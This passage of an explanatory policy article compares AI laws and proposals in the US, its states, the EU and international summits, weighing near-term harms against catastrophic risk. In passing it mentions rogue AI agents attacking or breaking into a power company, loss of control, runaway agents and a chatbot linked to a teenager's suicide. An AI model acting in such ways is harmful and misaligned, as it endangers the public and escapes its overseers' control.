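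The Great American AI Act, a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind but freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes opposition from labour unions and consumer advocates, and reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

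### The same people often act on both

The framings often share supporters in legislatures, which suggests they don't really compete. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal sponsored the GUARD Act and a bill requiring developers to submit advanced systems to a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing one without complying. Hawley also sponsored the layoff bill, and at a hearing in September he proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, a position that Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act, are working on a frontier safety bill.

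State legislatures fit this pattern. Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 two weeks apart. New York adopted a law on companion chatbots in its 2025 budget and passed the RAISE Act the following month. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state senate, had earlier written a law against addictive social media feeds for children.

Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, sponsored a bill in 2026 that addressed both catastrophic and near-term risks. It would have required frontier developers to publish one plan for public safety and another for protecting children. The White House told Utah's lawmakers that it opposed the bill, which then died.

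The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of risk in one law. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators spent much of the final talks in 2023 on adding them, following the release of ChatGPT, while France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation instead. But the bans on manipulation and the labelling duties stayed in, and the European Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46. In late 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and education, by up to 16 months, citing the burden on businesses rather than the dangers of frontier models.

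### From Bletchley to Delhi

International summits now focus less on catastrophe, but no more on jobs, elections or children. At Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It also mentioned bias and privacy.

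France renamed the event the AI Action Summit when it hosted in February 2025, and used it to announce large investments. US Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. More than 80 countries endorsed the summit's declaration, which concentrated on access to AI, economic growth and social benefits.

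Once extinction left the summit agenda, governments mostly talked about growth, not the near-term harms that critics of extinction talk might have expected them to take up. Some of those harms did get more attention in Paris, where work and the environment were official themes. Concern about catastrophe returned in 2026 because of break-ins and resignations, not because of the summits.

### Measures that serve both aims

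Some legal tools are useful whichever danger worries a politician more, at least if lawmakers define them broadly enough.

| Tool | Use against near-term harms | Use against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Show which products injure users | Reveal near misses and loss of control |
| Outside audits | Check safeguards for children | Check for dangerous abilities and weak oversight |
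| Whistleblower protection | Covers staff who see a harmful product | Covers staff who see a reckless release |
| Liability | Compensates victims | Deters smaller disasters, but not extinction |
| Age checks | Keep minors off some services | None |
| Wage insurance | Supports workers who take lower-paid jobs | None |
| Limits on training | Might slow job losses | Delay more dangerous models |

Existing American laws mostly don't take advantage of the overlap between the two kinds of risk. A teenager's suicide after months with a chatbot wouldn't ordinarily be a critical safety incident under SB 53, and the reports due under SB 243 won't cover an AI agent that breaks into a power company. A state that wants to know about both has to run two reporting systems. The EU's definition of a serious incident is more practical because it includes one person's death or serious injury as well as severe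 disruption of critical infrastructure.

Whistleblower protection has a similar gap. SB 53 mainly protects employees who assess safety risks and who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the committee that approved the GUARD Act, has proposed a bill that would also protect people who report other serious dangers from AI to public health or safety. It could cover an engineer who reports what a chatbot tells children, but it has not become law.

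Companies can sometimes escape liability by keeping cases out of court. The law professor Myriam Gilles told a Senate panel that new rights to sue don't help if contracts force cases into private arbitration (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). A bill from Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, would stop this when a minor is harmed online. Protecting victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack in the same way would require a separate clause.

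Conflicts mostly arise from bargains, such as the White House's offer on state laws. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed another, which would give developers immunity from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if they published technical information about their models. Researchers would learn more about the models, but a patient whose doctor relied on a bad answer could find it harder to recover damages from the developer. Age checks and training limits would conflict in this way only if a bargain linked them.

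### Where lawmakers had to choose

A week after Jacob Coxon resigned, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their evaluation bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their GUARD Act was also awaiting a vote. They could ask for both, but leaders rarely give one pair of senators two votes in a short session, so this is close to what critics call distraction.

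But the GUARD Act had already been ready for a Senate vote for 120 days when Coxon resigned, which is evidence against blaming his warning for its delay. A bill letting victims sue over sexual deepfakes had been waiting even longer. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but the House never took it up. Supporters of child-safety legislation disagreed over the KIDS Act. Several senators considered it too weak and wanted a "duty of care", which would make platforms responsible for preventing harm to children. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some on chatbots.

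Leaders prioritised neither kind of risk. Solender reports that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled in September that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, and warned against stifling innovation. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Their positions held back both the evaluation bill and the children's bills, and probably explain more of the delay than competition between the two.

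After the election, supporters of child safety turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate's version included Hawley and Durbin's measure on suing platforms that facilitate child abuse. Such a bill can carry only so many unrelated measures before someone objects, so here too a frontier safety bill could in principle displace a children's one, though there is no public sign that one did.

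There has been less competition between the kinds of risk in enforcement, because different offices handle them. The FTC enforces the rules on fake nudes, California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and injured users can sue under SB 243 themselves. The EU's AI Office supervises the most capable models, while national authorities police most other uses. The clearest example of choosing between risks when assigning staff is still Britain's decision that its AI Security Institute would not focus on bias. Smaller governments may face that choice more often, because few people can test an advanced model and companies pay them far more than governments do.

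Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The Democrat Ted Lieu has already asked his party's leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI. The committee could hear evidence on both chatbots and runaway agents, but Trump could still veto any resulting legislation.
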